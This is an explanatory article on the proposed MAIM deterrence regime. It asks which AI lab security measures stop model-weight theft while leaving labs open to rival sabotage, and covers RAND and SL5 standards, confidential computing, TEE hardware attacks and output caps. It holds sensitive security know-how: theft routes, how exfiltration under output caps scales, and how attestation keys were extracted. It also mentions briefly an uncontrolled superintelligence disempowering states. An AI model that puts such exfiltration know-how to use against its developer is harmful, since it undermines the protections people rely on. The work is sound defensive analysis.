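# Which AI lab security measures stop weight theft without blocking rival strikes

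## Why secure a lab against thieves but leave it open to attack

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime for advanced AI in which rival states keep the ability to disable each other's most threatening AI projects, so that no state can expect to win a race to dominance. It was proposed in a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* has a short summary. The three also want labs to protect their trained models from theft, so they are asking for labs that are very hard to steal from but still fairly easy to disable.

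Ordinary security practice rarely separates protection against theft from protection against damage. A bank wants its vault both locked and fireproof. Under MAIM, an AI lab needs to be secure against theft but open to attack by rivals, so someone has to decide whether each lock, guard and concrete roof stops thieves or blocks attacks.

### What a thief gets

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they hold most of what the developer paid for. RAND (2024), a US research institute, interviewed 32 security and AI experts about how to protect them. At the time, training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research. The thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network the numbers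 fit into, and computers to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would cover more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen model.

The architecture is harder to guard than the weights. Many engineers need to know it, one of them could carry it out in their head, and a thief who has the weights might be able to infer it. The weights fill terabytes, so nobody can memorize them, and a defender can watch for a transfer that large.

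If the theft succeeds, though, the owner cannot recall the file or learn how many further copies exist. Anyone with a copy can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

A wrecked data center, unlike a stolen model, can be replaced. The owner can buy new chips, repair the power supply and, if a copy of the weights survives elsewhere, load it and carry on. Even if every copy is destroyed, a developer that still has its data, methods and money can train the model again. This may take months or years, and in a race the delay may matter more than the money. But the damage is temporary, and it doesn't spread the model to anyone. Sabotage therefore appeals to a strategist who wants to slow a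 rival down without arming anyone else.

### The deterrence argument

MAIM is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, a state that builds such a system could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, or every state's security, including its own, if it loses control. Rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

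Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe rivals also have the means to stop a bid for AI dominance. Frontier training needs a great many chips, with power and cooling to match, and they consider such a project relatively easy to sabotage, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on the building. They argue that a government that knows all this expects rivals to disable its project, so it does not bid for dominance.

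The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because each fears retaliation. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM mostly threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. That threat fails if the project can survive the attack, which is why these strategists care so much about the concrete around a data center. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also urges the United States to make clear that it will retaliate against any destabilizing AI project by a rival, and to expand its capacity for cyberattack so that the warning is credible. MAIM's proponents expect it to become the default among states.

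How much has to be true for a rival to reason this way? The think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) has reconstructed the premises for the case of China watching the United States. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they include these:

- An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, could go very far.
- The side with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversary's AI work, then build a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage, perhaps with entirely new weapons.
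- A superintelligence that the United States failed to control might disempower both countries, which is no better for China than American dominance.
- China tracks American AI development closely, and is good at espionage.

The premise about espionage is easy to accept, but the one about an intelligence explosion is a forecast, and much of the argument depends on it. No rational government would risk a war over a data center if a lead in AI brought only a few years of strong exports.

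Preventing theft could also remove one reason rivals have not to attack, if they are holding back partly because they expect to steal the results. In a comment under the center's newsletter, a reader relays the writer Robert Wright's point that, on current projections, a rational adversary should already have started sabotaging American projects. The reader wonders whether the apparent lack of sabotage means that adversaries expect espionage to give them the upper hand. This is conjecture, and good covert sabotage would leave little visible evidence.

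### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the ways of disabling a project on an escalation ladder, from the quiet to the violent.

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival's project is doing and what there is to target.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders, planted or blackmailed, tamper with the weights, the training data or the factories that make the chips. Hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
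3. **Overt cyberattack.** The attacker goes after the cooling system of a data center, or the power plant that feeds it, and accepts that the victim will notice.
4. **Physical strike.** The attacker destroys or disables the data center with weapons.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens or hits things that have nothing to do with AI.

The ladder does not list weight theft. Theft leaves the victim's project running as before, but the victim loses its lead. Once a rival can run the same model, the victim can no longer expect owning it to bring dominance.

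So theft is another way for a rival to spoil a bid for dominance. A lab that makes its weights impossible to steal removes this fairly bloodless option, leaving the rival only tampering or open attack to stop the project. Strong theft protection can also hinder spying, the lowest rung of the escalation ladder, because the measures that keep a foreign service away from the weights may also keep it from learning how far the project has come. Without that knowledge, a rival may strike too late or, worse, on a false alarm. The Center for AI Safety lists transparency about AI infrastructure among the conditions for a stable MAIM regime, along with clear protocols for escalation and data centers built far from cities, so that an attack on one does not grow into a broader conflict.

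### Two calls that need sorting

Because their scheme depends on rivals being able to disable each other's projects, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call for formal understandings between states against fortifying data centers. A Cold War precedent is the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses. If one side could protect its training runs from attack, it could race ahead without fear of a strike. The other side might also decide to strike before the fortifications were finished.

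Their call to protect the weights comes from a different part of the strategy, the part on nonproliferation, and has different enemies in view. A terrorist group has no frontier data center for anyone to threaten, so deterrence of this kind gets no grip on it. With a stolen model it might engineer a biological weapon or run cyberattacks. So the strategists want labs to guard weights like classified intelligence, governments to track high-end chips and stop smuggling, and developers to build in safeguards against malicious use. (Whether labs should also try to keep their weights from a rival superpower is a matter of dispute.)

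The call to secure labs against theft and the call to leave them open to attack appear in separate chapters, but both apply to the same fences, cables and staff. If two states banned everything that makes a data center more secure, they would leave the weights exposed to theft. But if they allowed any measure with an anti-theft purpose, either government could build a bunker and claim it was there to prevent theft, which would be partly true. The two calls are compatible only if someone can examine each of a site's security measures and determine whether it prevents copying, disabling or both.

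Some measures clearly protect against only theft or only attack. An output cap, a hardware limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, slows a thief but does nothing about a missile. Thick rock overhead stops a missile but not a hacker with a login. An air gap is harder to classify because it removes every network connection to the outside world, which shuts out both thieves and saboteurs who would have used those connections.

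Security engineers divide their work into three aims: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered), and availability (keeping the system running). Weight theft breaches confidentiality, tampering with a training run attacks integrity, and a physical strike attacks availability. MAIM requires high confidentiality, but a rival state must still be able to disrupt availability.

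Integrity is a less clear case, because covert sabotage requires some weakness in it and so do many thefts. A thief who plants code to smuggle the weights out, for example, is altering the system. If a lab fixes the weakness that allows this, it also blocks sabotage that depends on the same weakness.

RAND's security scale for AI labs covers only confidentiality. Its five levels rank labs by the attacker they should be able to stop: amateurs at level 1, opportunistic professionals at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, standard operations by the leading state services at level 4, and the most capable states' top-priority operations at Security Level 5 (SL5). RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, though it acknowledged that integrity and availability also matter.

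An SL5 rating therefore doesn't show whether a lab would survive a rival strike, though some of the measures that earn the rating may also keep saboteurs out. SL5 is the top of RAND's scale, and it was far off when RAND drew the scale up. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

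### No agreement yet

There is no agreement against fortifying data centers. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI planned for November, both announced after a three-day summit in Washington in September. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The incident channel sets no rule about what either country may build, but it could be of some use to MAIM because one government could use it to ask the other whether a failure was an accident.

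In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement as concerning who launches a major military operation, and mentioned no limits on striking data centers or on hardening them (making them harder to disable by physical strike). Tariffs are on the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

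Attacks on data centers elsewhere are adding to the pressure for more hardening. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, lists places where they have been attacked, including the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. In *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk to AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin recounts how Ukrainian drones took out three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Russia now wants to camouflage its data centers and may move them underground, according to Cawley (2026), in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*. The United Arab Emirates, facing the threat of Iranian strikes, is urgently revising the plans for its giant AI data center. Rochefort (2026) writes in *Guerre en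 Iran* that such a site now needs to be designed like a military base.

These attacks are ordinary war and have little to do with MAIM. Ukraine was retaliating against Russia, and there was no bid for AI dominance to prevent. An understanding between the US and China would not bind Russia or the Emirates. Still, an owner has good reason to build a roof that keeps out a neighbor's drones, and that roof will also keep out some of the weapons a superpower might use.

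## How to test whether a measure stops theft, attack or both

An inspector who has to classify a measure such as a drone-proof roof learns little from asking what it is for. It is more useful to work out which attacks would succeed without the measure and fail with it. That takes four steps:

1. Name the aim or aims that the measure serves: confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. Trace the routes a thief could take to the weights (remotely, through an insider, or by entering the building) and find the step that the measure blocks.
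3. Do the same for four kinds of rival strike: covert tampering, open cyberattack, an attack on power and cooling, and a physical strike on the building.
4. Ask whether some other measure would stop the same theft while doing less to block strikes.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

- Theft only: the measure makes theft much harder and leaves strikes about as likely to succeed as before.
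- Strike only: it makes at least one kind of strike much harder and does little against theft.
- Both: it does a lot against theft and a lot against at least one kind of strike.
- Trade-off: it makes theft harder and makes the site easier to disable.

A verdict of "both" should specify which kind of strike the measure blocks, because two states may want to keep cyber sabotage possible and not care about missiles, or the reverse. They would also have to agree on what counts as "much harder". For simplicity, the worked example below counts a measure if it cuts an attack's chance of success by at least half.

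### Naming the aim

For the first step, an inspector can start with the tables in CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), a US instruction for securing the government's most sensitive computer systems. The tables mark whether each measure protects confidentiality, integrity, availability or some combination of them. Rules for storing and transporting drives protect confidentiality alone. Controls on where information may flow protect confidentiality and integrity. Emergency power, fire protection and the choice of location protect availability alone. Control over who enters the building protects all three.

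These marks are only a start, because availability covers so many kinds of disruption. A generator keeps the machines running through a storm or an attack on the grid, but not through a direct hit. A locked door protects them from someone with a hammer, but not from a missile. A missing mark can also mislead. Protection against electromagnetic pulses, which can burn out electronics, makes a site harder to disable, but CNSS gives it no mark because it is not in the standard sets of measures.

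If a lab reports that it meets a published standard, the standard's scope is another clue to what its measures stop. RAND's report covers only theft and omits the poisoning of training data from its list of attacks, on the grounds that poisoning is less likely to be part of a theft.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from frontier labs, lists all three aims as objectives in its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026). It expects hostile states to want the models for themselves or to want to stop a rival from having them. Under the draft, a lab that fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys follows different rules for secure rooms from one that also fears sabotage. One site could therefore be easier to sabotage than another even if both follow the draft.

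The draft's section on physical protection has only three controls: escorts for visitors, entrances with interlocking doors, and shielding against leaking signals. None keeps the power on or protects against a blast, although availability is one of the draft's objectives. This first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare, and later versions will draw on existing government baselines, including CNSS's.

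The US standards agency NIST published its own draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) don't list the three aims together, but they discuss threats to each: model theft, data poisoning and sabotage, and attacks that overload a service until it fails. They cover only the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to separate work.

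| Document | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Building, power and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Yes | No | No | Only as a way in for thieves |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Secure rooms, but no physical controls for power or blast |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Yes | Yes, without naming it as an aim | Yes, without naming it as an aim | Left to separate work |

None of the three scope statements mentions missiles or bombs, so compliance with any of these documents is little evidence of whether a physical strike would work. Compliance with general security standards is even weaker evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models and concludes that they were not designed for such sites.

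### Tracing thefts and strikes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, and most fit one of the three routes. A remote thief exploits a software flaw, logs in with a stolen password, or queries the model through its public interface to collect enough answers to train an imitation. An insider may be an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or blackmailed, or an agent it planted as a job candidate. Physical entry ranges from someone posing as a cleaner and carrying a USB stick to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the building. A dishonest supplier can open any of these routes.

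All of these thefts except imitation have the same four stages: getting in, reaching the weights, copying them, and getting the copy out. An output cap acts on the last stage, so it works against a hacker or an insider who tries to send the file over the network, but not against someone who walks out with a drive. An inspector should write such gaps down because, as RAND warns, extra security on one route doesn't make up for weakness on another. A thief could avoid the measure by stealing a less secure copy of the weights kept elsewhere.

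The four kinds of strike need the same treatment, since they make very different demands on the attacker:

- Covert tampering shares the first two stages of a theft. The saboteur has to get in and reach the weights, the training data or the code, but doesn't need to carry anything out.
- An open cyberattack also has to get in, though not necessarily to the machines that hold the weights. The computers that run the cooling may be enough.
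- An attack on power and cooling can take place outside the fence, for example at a substation.
- A physical strike on the building needs nobody inside at all.

As a rule of thumb, a measure that stops data from leaving probably protects only against theft, since a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. A measure that stops people or code from getting in probably hinders both thieves and saboteurs. Measures that help the building survive damage rarely affect thieves.

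The inspector should also ask how long a successful strike would halt the project, because a two-day outage may not help a rival much. Guo and Tomlinson recommend spare hardware, regular saved copies of a training run, and software that recomputes only the work lost when a machine fails. Large AI data centers need all of these anyway, since their hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. But these measures would also shorten the outage after some kinds of sabotage, so the inspector has to count them as protection against strikes.

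The Foundation for American Innovation points out that checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, can be used for recovery but are also portable. Keeping more of them in more places makes a project harder to disable but easier to steal from. The verdict on extra checkpoints is "strike only", with a note that they increase the risk of theft.

### Looking for a substitute

The fourth step matters most for measures that hinder both thieves and attackers. Suppose an owner wants walls two meters thick and says, correctly, that they keep burglars out. Thiergart and colleagues call for intrusion alarms that bring a response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secret material, and a much thinner wall can delay most burglars for that long. The extra concrete adds little against theft, so the inspector can classify it as protection against strikes.

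A substitute has to stop the same thieves as the measure it replaces. One that stops criminals but not a foreign intelligence service can't replace a measure that stops both. The two states would also have to agree on how much more a substitute may cost before an owner can refuse it. If no substitute exists, they must either allow the strike protection or accept a higher risk of theft.

### Measures that make a site easier to disable

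Some of the strictest theft protections make a site easier to sabotage. At SL5, RAND wants no backup for the keys that unlock the weights. A thief then has no recovery system to attack or recovery key to steal. But a saboteur who destroys a key makes every copy that depends on it permanently useless, without touching the copies.

RAND also puts security ahead of availability at this level. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network that holds the weights, even to diagnose a serious fault. This rule closes a route for thieves, who may break something on purpose, hoping staff will rush to plug in a repair tool. It can also prolong outages, including those a rival causes.

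Keeping copies of the weights on only a few closely watched systems also gives a thief fewer places to try and an attacker fewer to destroy. Thiergart and colleagues require each weight enclave to be in a single facility. A lab can have several enclaves, so this rule makes a project fragile only if the lab has few of them.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) sketches an AI data center meant to withstand hostile states. It tolerates delays and works only intermittently, with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. The whole design has limited availability, which is a trade-off in the sense used here, but the lack of networking also blocks many cyberattacks. An inspector would have to judge each part of such a design separately against each kind of strike.

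Trade-off measures suit MAIM well because they protect the weights and leave rivals a way to stop the project. Owners have less reason to want them, because accidents are more common than strikes and losing a key by accident is as permanent as having a saboteur destroy it. A site that is very easy to disable might also tempt a rival to strike early, on weak evidence.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the test. Each is the chance that one determined attempt succeeds.

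| Measure | Weight theft | Cyber sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Output cap | 5% | 60% | 90% |
| Deep burial | 38% | 60% | 30% |
| Air gap | 10% | 15% | 90% |

The output cap reduces the chance of theft by seven-eighths and does nothing about either strike, so the verdict is theft only.

Deep burial cuts a missile's chance of success by two-thirds and a thief's by one-twentieth. It takes 30 percentage points off the missile's chance for every point it takes off the thief's, so it counts as a measure against strikes only, even though its owner could truthfully say that it reduces theft.

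The air gap cuts both theft and cyber sabotage by three-quarters but has no effect on a missile strike. If the two states want cyber sabotage to stay possible, the air gap counts as stopping both theft and attack, which is a problem for them. If they care only about keeping missile strikes possible, it counts as stopping theft only, and they can allow it. The air gap itself is the same in both cases, so no inspector can classify it until the states have said which strikes they want to preserve.

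A missile strike on another power's territory is an act of war, and a government may doubt that its rival would ever order one. Cyber sabotage is a more believable threat because it has milder consequences for the attacker. States that permit air gaps and rely on missiles would keep the weapon that is more reliable in this example but that they are less likely to use.

On these figures, the output cap could replace the air gap, since it stops more theft and leaves cyber sabotage at 60%. In practice, however, the two measures stop partly different thieves. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

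### Where the test goes wrong

It is easy to mislabel which threat a measure addresses. CNSS lists power equipment under availability, but Thiergart and colleagues want dedicated power conditioning so that spies cannot read signals from the power line. The CNSS tables also list emergency shutoff under availability, presumably because cutting the power in time can save the equipment, but a saboteur inside the building could use the same switch to turn off the machines.

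The owner's stated purpose, even when honest, is also a poor guide to what a measure stops. Operators install fault-tolerant software because chips break, but it works just as well when someone breaks them deliberately. Comer and Young start their designs from goals and the losses to prevent, then choose measures. An inspector can follow the same order by asking what an attacker could still do to the site before asking what the owner intended.

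It is also a mistake to test measures only one at a time. Suppose a rival tries both cyber sabotage and a missile, and that the success of one doesn't depend on the other. With no protection, both fail only 4% of the time (0.4 × 0.1), so the rival disables the site 96% of the time. The same sum for the other cases gives:

| Measures in place | Chance that at least one strike works |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
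| Air gap | 91.5% |
| Deep burial | 72% |
| Air gap and deep burial | 40.5% |

The air gap takes off 4.5 points by itself and burial takes off 24, but together they take off 55.5. Either measure leaves the rival one good way to disable the site, and the pair leaves none. A list of individually permitted measures could therefore add up to a site that rivals cannot reliably stop. (If the rival would never fire a missile, burial changes nothing and the air gap alone cuts its chances from 60% to 15%.)

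Theft protections combine in the same way. An output cap looks weak at a site where anyone can leave with a drive, and bag searches look weak where a hacker can send the weights over the network. Used together, each covers the other's gap. The inspector should therefore test each measure in its actual setting and then test the whole site.

Real inspectors would not have percentages this precise. RAND asked its experts to score the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5, and they agreed much more about weak attackers than about the leading state services. Inspectors from two rival countries would probably also disagree most about those state services, which are the attackers that matter most to MAIM.

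Some verdicts hold even if people disagree widely about the estimates. If burial cut theft from 40% to 30%, five times the reduction in the example, its verdict would still be "strike only" under the at-least-half rule. The air gap's verdict is more sensitive to the estimates. If the air gap cut cyber sabotage only to 35%, instead of 15%, its verdict would change from "both" to "theft only".

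## Encryption, confidential computing and limits on outgoing data

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can restore it. A thief who copies encrypted weights without the key cannot use them. Encryption does not make a data center harder to destroy with a missile, so it is an obvious measure to permit for states that want to stop theft but keep strikes possible.

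No computer can run a large model at a useful speed while its weights stay encrypted. The processor has to decrypt them first, and a thief could copy them at that point. A lab can isolate the part of the processor where decryption happens, and limit how much data can leave if that isolation fails.

### Who holds the keys

RAND asks for encryption with keys of at least 128 bits even at the lowest of its five security levels. From level 2, it asks for 256-bit keys, stored in a dedicated system and never in an ordinary file. Nobody can guess a key of either length by trying all the possibilities, so a sensible thief would go after whoever holds it.

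Experts told RAND that even well-protected organizations may give a few people in operations or the legal department emergency access to every relevant key. RAND was worried because such access bypasses many other defenses, and some of these departments know little about technology.

Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve any operation on the keys that protect a lab's most capable models. A lab could enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Inside a weight enclave, they want each AI chip to keep its keys in a separate secure component that the rest of the computer (the host) cannot read.

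Encrypting stored weights is rated "theft only". It makes a thief's copy useless, but a saboteur who reaches the same storage can delete or overwrite the files without decrypting them. The exception is encryption that also detects changes to the data, which Thiergart and colleagues require on the links between chips and between sites. It would expose a saboteur who alters data in transit, so an inspector should note that it hinders covert tampering on those links.

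### Decryption inside the processor

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory, so a hacker who takes over the machine can copy the weights while the model runs. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor that even the operating system cannot read.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips:

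1. The server's main processor sets up a protected virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the server can neither read nor alter.
2. The AI chip starts up in a confidential mode.
3. Both processors produce signed reports on their state, including what software the virtual machine has loaded. This is called attestation.
4. Someone elsewhere, such as the owner of the weights, checks the reports. The AI chip releases the keys for the session only if they are valid.
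5. Data then travels in encrypted form between the main processor and the AI chip, and from one AI chip to another.

A lab can use the fourth step to control its weights by sending them out encrypted and giving the key only to a machine whose reports pass verification.

The weights end up unencrypted in the AI chip's memory. The chip reads them every time it runs the model, and *CloakLM* (2026) explains that encrypting that memory would slow each read too much. Instead, the hardware controls which programs can read the memory. This stops a hacker but might not stop someone with the right tools and physical access to the chip.

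In attestation, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the software as it loads, then signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone with the manufacturer's certificate can check the signature. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the chipmaker AMD's confidential computing technology, warns that attestation proves only which code the machine loaded. An approved program with a bug that leaks weights will still pass the check.

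The owner of the weights also has to trust the manufacturer not to have built in a back door, to write sound firmware, and to keep its root keys safe. The owner must also trust whoever has physical possession of the server.

### How far current chips fall short

Confidential computing was one of two points on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed. They considered it a major improvement for weight security, although in mid-2024 the version for AI chips was not ready for production. RAND includes it from level 4 up, on three conditions:

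- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only audited, signed code that the lab has specified in advance, and this code outputs nothing except the model's responses.

AI chips failed the first condition in 2024 and still failed it in March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues noted that the vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. The draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and the memory, where the weights are unencrypted.

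Thiergart and colleagues also object that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the TEE of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. They want the AI chip to do both itself. It would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and restore access only after encrypting the results. A hacker who controlled the host could not override this.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks because, as RAND points out, a thief can run a function that returns a single weight repeatedly until it has returned all of them. Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips have no defense against permitted operations that together leak the model. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design whose firmware checks both each operation and the order of operations. A lab could also merge operations into larger blocks and verify that no sequence of blocks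 can leak data. This needs no help from the chipmaker but may be more complicated for the lab.

Closing most of the other gaps does require the chipmaker's help. Security features take years to develop and must be in the design before production starts, so the draft urges labs to negotiate with vendors early. It lists whether suitable chips will arrive in time as an open question.

### Attacks on the hardware

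*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, shows why the exclusion of physical attacks matters. In the attack it describes, the attacker inserts an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots to record the encrypted data passing through.

Memory encryption in current trusted execution environments (TEEs) can still leak data. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), these TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same. An attacker who sees a ciphertext recur can work out what data it stands for and build up a dictionary.

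The researchers used this to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys can run AI workloads on Nvidia chips without any TEE protection, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The researchers told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's chips are vulnerable because their attestation depends on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Thiergart and colleagues criticize the same dependence.

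The danger to weights is indirect, because a forged report could trick a lab into sending its key to a machine with no protection. Labs that run their models on someone else's servers are most at risk, since the owner has plenty of time to open the servers.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out shortly before *TEE.fail* and worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses point to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach secrets through the wrong address. *TEE.fail* was the first of these attacks to work on DDR5, which current servers use.

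The chipmakers treated these physical attacks as out of scope, not as flaws to fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the attack does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations, as does its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about a similar attack. AMD has made at least one exception, announcing in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* fixes released in December 2025 for an attack that also required physical access. Those fixes were firmware updates, but according to *TEE Anchor*, a manufacturer has to change the encryption engine inside the processor to fix the repetition that *TEE.fail* exploits.

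In the vendors' defense, these attacks require physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers resist them better for that reason, and *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the new attacks confirm that physical threats belong outside the threat model. That position is reasonable for a bank that rents cloud servers, but less reassuring for an AI lab that expects a foreign intelligence service to recruit one of its technicians. Until the chips can resist these attacks, the lab has to rely on guards and physical barriers to keep an interposer out.

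Two attacks published in 2026 need no physical access and are harder for a vendor to dismiss. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only way to extract the root secret behind the attestation key on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. The other attack, Fabricked, exploits the way AMD's processors route memory during startup. It gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and lets the host forge attestation reports, and the attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. Hackers who took over a lab's own servers would have the same position as that host.

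Confidential computing closes the easiest route for a remote thief who has already broken into the server, but a lab would be unwise to depend on it alone against a state. The verdict depends on the kind of strike. Confidential computing stops a hacker from altering the weights as well as reading them, so for covert tampering the verdict is "both". No obvious substitute would stop the theft but allow the tampering, because anyone who can change the code can make it output the weights. For other kinds of strike the verdict is "theft only", because whoever controls the host can still switch it off, and confidential computing doesn't protect the power supply or the building.

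### Doubts about the cryptography itself

All of this assumes the encryption and signatures are sound. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in December that their unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

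Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed only that the discovery is new and valid (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The day before, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance telling operators of classified and military systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used for signing software. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone has broken these methods (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

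Signatures matter to an AI lab because attestation and approved code both depend on them. If an attacker could forge the manufacturer's signature, they could run any code in a TEE and it would still pass attestation. A key or algorithm built into a chip may be harder to update than software. The NSA warns that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection could need costly replacement.

The agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A thief could do this with weights, though the delay would reduce their value more than it would for diplomatic cables. A frontier model that takes five years to decrypt will probably be far behind the frontier by then and of little use in a race, although a terrorist might still find it useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier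 than they had intended.

### Output caps

An output cap works even if every other protection has failed. It relies on the weights being huge and a model's useful output, such as text and code, being small. A lab can enforce a cap with something as simple as a slow cable, which no hacker can speed up remotely.

RAND's example for level 4 is a limit of 5% of the weights' size a year, counted across all network connections to the outside. For a model of 2 terabytes the calculation goes as follows:

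- 5% of 2,000 gigabytes is 100 gigabytes a year.
- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cap is about 3.2 kilobytes a second.
- At that speed a full copy takes 20 years.
- A token of text takes up about 4 bytes, so the cap allows about 800 tokens a second.

A cap of eight hundred tokens a second allows about 68 million a day. That is enough to give a thousand employees 68,000 tokens each, or some 50,000 words, which is more than most people want to read in a day. Ten million customers would get about seven tokens each, or five words. A public service that sent out a million tokens a second would need a cap at least that high, and a thief using all of it could copy the model in under six days.

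The 20-year figure is also too optimistic, because a thief may not need a full copy. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. Many models also consist of separate expert parts, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the weights are effectively at most a tenth of the file's size.

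| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 100 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, 16 bits per weight | 2,000 GB | 20 years |
| RAND's minimum tenfold discount | 200 GB | 2 years |
| Full copy, 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 5 years |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 125 GB | 15 months |

To get back to 20 years with the tenfold discount, the lab has to lower the cap to 10 gigabytes a year, or about 80 tokens a second, which is tight even for internal use.

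However, the times in the table are for a thief who uses the whole cap without being noticed. A thief who uses only a tenth of it to avoid detection needs ten times as long, so even the smallest theft in the table would take more than 12 years.

The cap has to cover total outgoing data, not just each user's share. At level 3, RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. A hacker who controlled all 50 could remove 50 gigabytes a month. Over a year that is 600 gigabytes, or 30% of the 2-terabyte model. At level 5, RAND's limit for a completely isolated network is also 50 gigabytes a month, but it covers everything that leaves, including drives and paper, and several people have to review each transfer.

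RAND's experts may disagree about such limits partly because they have different kinds of sites in mind. A cap on outgoing data would seem to cause little disruption at a site that only trains models and serves its own researchers, but severe disruption at one that serves the public.

RAND proposes that public services use a different kind of hardware, modeled on the tamper-proof boxes where banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable cryptographic keys. The box would hold the weights and answer queries but have no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

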